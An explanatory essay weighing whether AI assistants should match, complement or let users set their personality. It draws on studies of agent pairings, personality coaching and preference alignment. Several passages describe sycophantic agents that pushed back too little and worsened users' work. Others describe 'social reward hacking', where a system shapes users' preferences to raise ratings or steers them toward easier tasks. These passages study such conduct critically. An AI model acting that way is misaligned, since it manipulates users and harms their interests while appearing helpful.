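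Ju and Aral also ran 1,152 of the ads on X. An increase of one standard deviation in rated text quality went with a 7.0% higher click rate, and the same increase in image quality went with a 3.9% lower cost per click, or about $0.30. Multiplying 0.39 by 7.0%, the researchers estimate that the largest pairing effect would increase clicks by about 2.7%.

That estimate combines two separate results and applies the figure for text quality to a difference in overall quality, so it doesn't directly measure how pairing affects clicks. The link between ratings and clicks may also be less certain than it looks. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2026), a companion paper based on the same platform, Ju and Aral describe at least part of this link as marginal and not statistically significant.

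After the task, people answered 35 questions about how well they had worked with their partner, including questions about communication, effort and mutual support. No single pairing reliably changed these ratings. The largest estimates were around 0.20 standard deviations, and the study may have been too small to detect differences of that size. But if the effects on quality are real, an agent can make people's ads worse without seeming noticeably worse to work with. A developer who chose pairings by asking users how the collaboration felt could miss this harm.

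To find out why some pairings did badly, Ju and Aral had a language model label the chat logs for the three most harmful pairings. In each, the agent questioned the person slightly less and took direction slightly more than an agent prompted to be low on the same trait. Ju and Aral suggest that these agents were too compliant to improve the work. For example, a conscientious agent might carefully follow an extravert's instructions for a headline when it should have questioned them.

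The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the differences were slight and the researchers didn't randomly assign how much each agent pushed back. Compliance is also unlikely to explain everything, because conscientious agents were associated with better text for open people. To account for that, the agents would have to comply with only some people, or compliance would have to harm only some people's work. Still, the explanation fits the concern about sycophancy, and developers can measure compliance in the conversation itself.

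The overall pattern is a reason to choose pairings by their results rather than by how closely the agent's personality resembles the user's. Ju and Aral conclude that similarity and difference are both too coarse to predict which pairings will work, and acknowledge that they couldn't fully predict the harmful ones. A developer would have to try several agents with many people and check the output, then repeat the test for other tasks and models. The experiment covered one kind of task, one 2024 model and a single session.

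The study has other limitations for developers. Every agent had a personality prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the best pairing beats an assistant without one. The prompts changed the agents' messages only slightly, with standardised differences of 0.12 to 0.17 on the researchers' language measures. The two researchers also cofounded a company that sells AI personalisation services.

The quality of the result can also be the wrong target. The think tank cares how good an ad is, and so does a person who might win a bonus for it. Ben might get a better mark if the assistant wrote his whole essay, but he would learn nothing. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, people paired with an AI made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people paired with a human, and those who delegated more got better text. An advertiser may lose nothing by delegating, but a student's progress has to be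 measured by what he can do afterwards on his own.

### People who want to change

An assistant fitted to Ruth's current profile assumes the profile will stay the same, but she may be trying to change it. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (Gander and Wagner, 2023) reports that most people want to change some of their traits, usually ones that they and others think they lack. Its two studies, with 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults, asked about character strengths, which are narrower and more positive than the Big Five traits.

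Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, tested whether a phone app called PEACH could help people change their personality traits. Each person chose a Big Five trait to raise or lower, and the app's chatbot coached them twice a day for three months with information, small tasks, feedback and encouragement. The most common goals among the trial's 1,523 adults were to become less neurotic (about 27%), more conscientious (26%) and more extraverted (25%), according to a later paper on personality coaching, *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*

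These goals are a problem for matching. Over a quarter of the participants chose to reduce the trait that an assistant faithfully matched to Ruth would share. Another quarter wanted to be more conscientious. If Ben wants the same, an assistant matched to him would set an example of the habits he wants to lose.

People who received the coaching reported more change in their chosen trait than the control group did. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, a later analysis of the trial's data, calls the trial the strongest evidence so far that an intervention can change broad traits in a nonclinical sample. But these results are self-reports, and someone who has spent three months trying to be tidy may describe themselves as tidier even if their behavior hasn't changed. The University of Zurich, where the project was based, says in *Personality app* that digital coaching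 needs more evidence.

A much smaller 2025 trial, *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, combined an app with scheduled coaching sessions. Of the 60 people who started, some with multiple sclerosis and some healthy older adults, 44 were still taking part at 12 weeks. Conscientiousness rose in the coached group compared with the waiting list, but neuroticism and anxiety didn't change, so coaching that helps one user get organised may not make an anxious user calmer.

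According to its protocol, *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*, the PEACH trial recruited people who were willing and motivated to change, so the percentages don't show how many people in general would pick each goal. People who want to be calmer may not want an assistant to work on it all day. Ruth might welcome coaching before a flight but resent it when she asks how long to boil an egg. The participants chose their own goals and signed up to pursue them, which is very different from an assistant deciding to lower a user's neuroticism because of their score.

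### The arguments for and against matching

The first argument for matching is that it can make an assistant more comfortable to use. A reserved person may find a chatty assistant tiring for the same reasons they find chatty people tiring, and they use the assistant every day. The evidence that people like assistants that resemble them is mixed and the benefit looks modest, but it is worth having because it recurs many times a day.

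Respect for difference is a stronger reason to match a user's personality. An ordinary assistant already has a personality that somebody else chose. In their article on the limits of personalisation, Kirk and colleagues describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because the preferences of typically fewer than 100 annotators, working under developers' guidelines, shape how a model responds to hundreds of millions of people. Refusing to match Ruth leaves her with an assistant fitted to other people and may suggest that her manner is a fault to correct.

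People also want an assistant to understand them. Kirk and colleagues compare a personalised model to a bespoke suit, which fits better than one off the rack, especially for someone far from the average build. They expect such a model to need fewer instructions and to make users feel that the technology is theirs. It could also serve people whom the defaults fit badly, such as speakers of less common dialects. These advantages come from adapting to the user, and few of them require the assistant to resemble the user.

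One argument against matching a user's personality concerns its effects over time. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that developers usually treat a person's goals as fixed and separate from the AI system, although a long relationship with the system can change them. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system while accounting for this mutual influence. The influence affects both what users want and how they judge whether the system is providing it, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that the system serves their interests.

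They warn in particular of "social reward hacking", where an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise a short-term measure, such as ratings or time spent talking, but harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it. An AI's resemblance to the user could be one of these cues. The researchers cite studies in which people took advice more readily from those they resembled and felt close to.

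They also describe three conflicts within a person, each linked to a basic psychological need. An assistant that satisfies Ben's wish to finish tonight may stop him from becoming competent. An assistant that makes more and more of Ruth's decisions as she would have made them can leave her less practised at deciding and less sure which preferences are her own. A withdrawn person may find a withdrawn assistant such easy company that friends, who expect compromise, seem like hard work. Matching the person faithfully does not resolve these conflicts, because the match is based on the person's present habits.

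### Preferences as a target

Following users' preferences instead of their traits would be better for Ben, who could ask for a plan and get one. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are still the wrong basic target for a general assistant. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and change them when they learn something new or think again.

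Choices are also an unreliable guide to values. Many AI systems infer preferences with a model called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people usually choose what is best for them and make random mistakes:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

Here β sets how consistently the person picks the better option, and utility measures how much they value an outcome. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they nearly always choose the option with the highest expected utility.

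Suppose the shorter connection would save Ruth time worth 0.5 units of utility. She might believe that it carries a 20% chance of missing her flight and that missing it would reduce her utility by 5 units, or that the chance is 5% and the reduction 20 units. Either way, the expected loss is 1 unit, so the three-hour layover is better by 0.5 units, and with β = 2 she picks it about 73% of the time.

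Now suppose the real chance is 5%. If missing the flight would cost her 5 units, her expected loss is only 0.25, and by her own values she should take the short connection. If it would cost her 20 units, she is right to take the long one. Her bookings look the same in both cases, so an assistant that learned only from them would keep recommending the long layover even if she is just wrong about the odds. The assistant could find out which case applies by telling her the odds and asking again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that behaviour alone can't distinguish some sensible accounts of what a person wants from very implausible ones, including the account that the person is trying to get what they don't want.

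They describe a further danger for a system that maximises its total reward across all the situations it meets. With *s* for the state of the world at each step and *c* for the context, such as the user's current instructions, the total is

U = Σₜ R(*s*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

Such a system can raise the total by doing a task better or by getting the user to ask for easier tasks. Personality matching has a similar loophole. If a developer retested Ruth every year and rewarded the assistant for a small gap between its answers and hers, the gap would shrink if either became more like the other.

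Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think preference matching suits limited tools in settings where people can readily weigh one value against another, such as travel planning. A tool that only booked Ruth's flights could reasonably follow her preferences, ideally after telling her the odds. For an assistant that helps with many parts of a person's life over a long period, they instead propose aiming for the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate what that role requires, much as societies have worked out what to expect of a doctor. A good doctor notices that a patient is frightened and explains things more slowly, without becoming frightened too.

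### The paternalism objection

Whoever decides what a good assistant does will probably work for the company that sells it. Companies can easily confuse what is good for users with what keeps them subscribed, and even a well-meaning developer may mistake an unusual temperament for a problem. If every assistant nudged its user toward being calm, organised and outgoing, millions of people would be pressured to become the same sort of person. Ruth never asked the company to make her calmer, and a matched assistant at least begins with how she describes herself.

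One reply is that matching is also a decision someone makes for the user. Ruth answered questions about whether she worries, but none about whether she wanted an assistant that worries. A developer who infers from her answers that she wants one is guessing at her interests just as much as a developer who gives her a calm assistant. Giving her accurate odds takes no choice away from her, since she can hear that the risk is 5% and still book the long layover.

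The reply is weaker when an assistant acts on what a user would supposedly endorse. Nobody can observe what Ruth would think after ideal reflection, and "you'll thank me later" can justify almost anything. Goals the user has stated are safer to act on. In their 2025 paper, Kirk and colleagues suggest "friction by design", small barriers that discourage people from relying on the AI when doing so would weaken their own abilities. They also suggest that an assistant could use evidence and sound argument to help users who seek to change their behaviour.

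Suppose Ben tells the assistant on Sunday that it shouldn't write his essays, then tells it to write one on Thursday night. The assistant could remind him of what he said, offer to work through the first paragraph with him, and write the essay if he still wants it after half an hour. Obeying at once would make Sunday's instruction pointless, and the delay makes it harder for Ben to lift the restriction on impulse. He can still lift it because he set it, and refusing outright would enforce it on an adult who has changed his mind, perhaps for a good reason. His university may have its own rule about the essay, which he can't waive.

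This doesn't answer every worry about influence, because if a year with an assistant has changed what Ben wants, the assistant has partly shaped his stated goals. Kirk and colleagues recommend oversight that would help users recognise patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse once aware of them. That could be as simple as a monthly note showing Ben how many paragraphs he wrote and how many the assistant wrote.

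### Choosing a design

The case for full matching is strongest when the assistant stands in for the user, such as when it drafts a message that should sound like Ruth. Advice is the weakest case, because an adviser with Ruth's outlook is likely to miss the same things she does.

Complementing a user's personality is reasonable for particular traits the user wants help with, and the developer can ask which ones those are. A general rule of giving the assistant opposite traits makes little sense, since it would give orderly Ruth a careless assistant. Ju and Aral's results don't support such a rule either, because some pairings of different traits did well and others did badly.

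A developer could also match the user's style but not their judgement. This limits manipulation and keeps much of the comfort of matching without copying Ruth's worries or blind spots. Style and judgement can't be fully separated, though, because tone affects how people think. In the study of adjustable personality described below, one participant used a chatbot to practise leading a difficult team, and the chatbot came across as harsh. They said its manner was affecting how they saw the team and their own ability to lead.

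The remaining option is to let users set the assistant's traits themselves. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a GPT-4.1 chatbot with eight five-position sliders. The sliders, drawn from earlier research on how language models behave, included decency, engagement, vibrancy, neuroticism, subservience and "serviceability" (helpfulness). People set all eight before a conversation and could move one after each exchange.

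Participants talked through three tasks in random order: a stressful week of deadlines, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and the problem of leading a team with one idle member and one stubborn one. The settings they ended up with depended on the task. For the nightmare, 58% settled on a chatbot that was high in helpfulness, depth, engagement and decency. For the team problem, 58% preferred a plainer one that was high mainly in decency and helpfulness. For the deadlines, 47% preferred a lively partner, while 38% preferred a calm assistant that was low on most traits but very helpful.

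Giving each person one assistant personality matched to their profile would have missed these differences between tasks. People also rated neuroticism and instability the least relevant of the eight traits in every task. This is slight evidence against giving anxious people an anxious assistant, but the study compared tasks, not people with different trait profiles, so it can't show what the most anxious participants wanted.

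Participants' trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 out of 5 after they used it, compared with 3.57 for AI in general beforehand. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues attribute the rise to a good experience and the chatbot's human-like warmth. But the study had no comparison group using a chatbot with a fixed personality, and the two ratings were for trust in different things, so the sliders may not have contributed to the rise. Fifteen of the 60 participants noticed little effect when they moved the sliders. Others found it hard to predict what a combination of settings would produce, and seven asked for ready-made personalities as a starting point.

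Letting users choose avoids the questionnaire and much of the paternalism, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant serves their interests. Ruth could set subservience to the maximum and enjoy the result. If Ju and Aral are right that agents did harm by pushing back too little, her work would get worse, and the teamwork ratings suggest that she might not notice. Earlier research on writing assistance also found that people are poor at predicting which settings they will like.

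Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend setting a reliable minimum for decency, engagement and helpfulness and letting users adjust the rest. A developer could add accuracy and a willingness to disagree to that minimum. The subservience slider would then change how politely the assistant objects, but not whether it objects. Ruth could choose a quiet tone for travel and a livelier one for cooking, and record separately that she is trying to worry less. This last setting should expire after a few months unless she renews it, because her goals may change before she thinks to update them.
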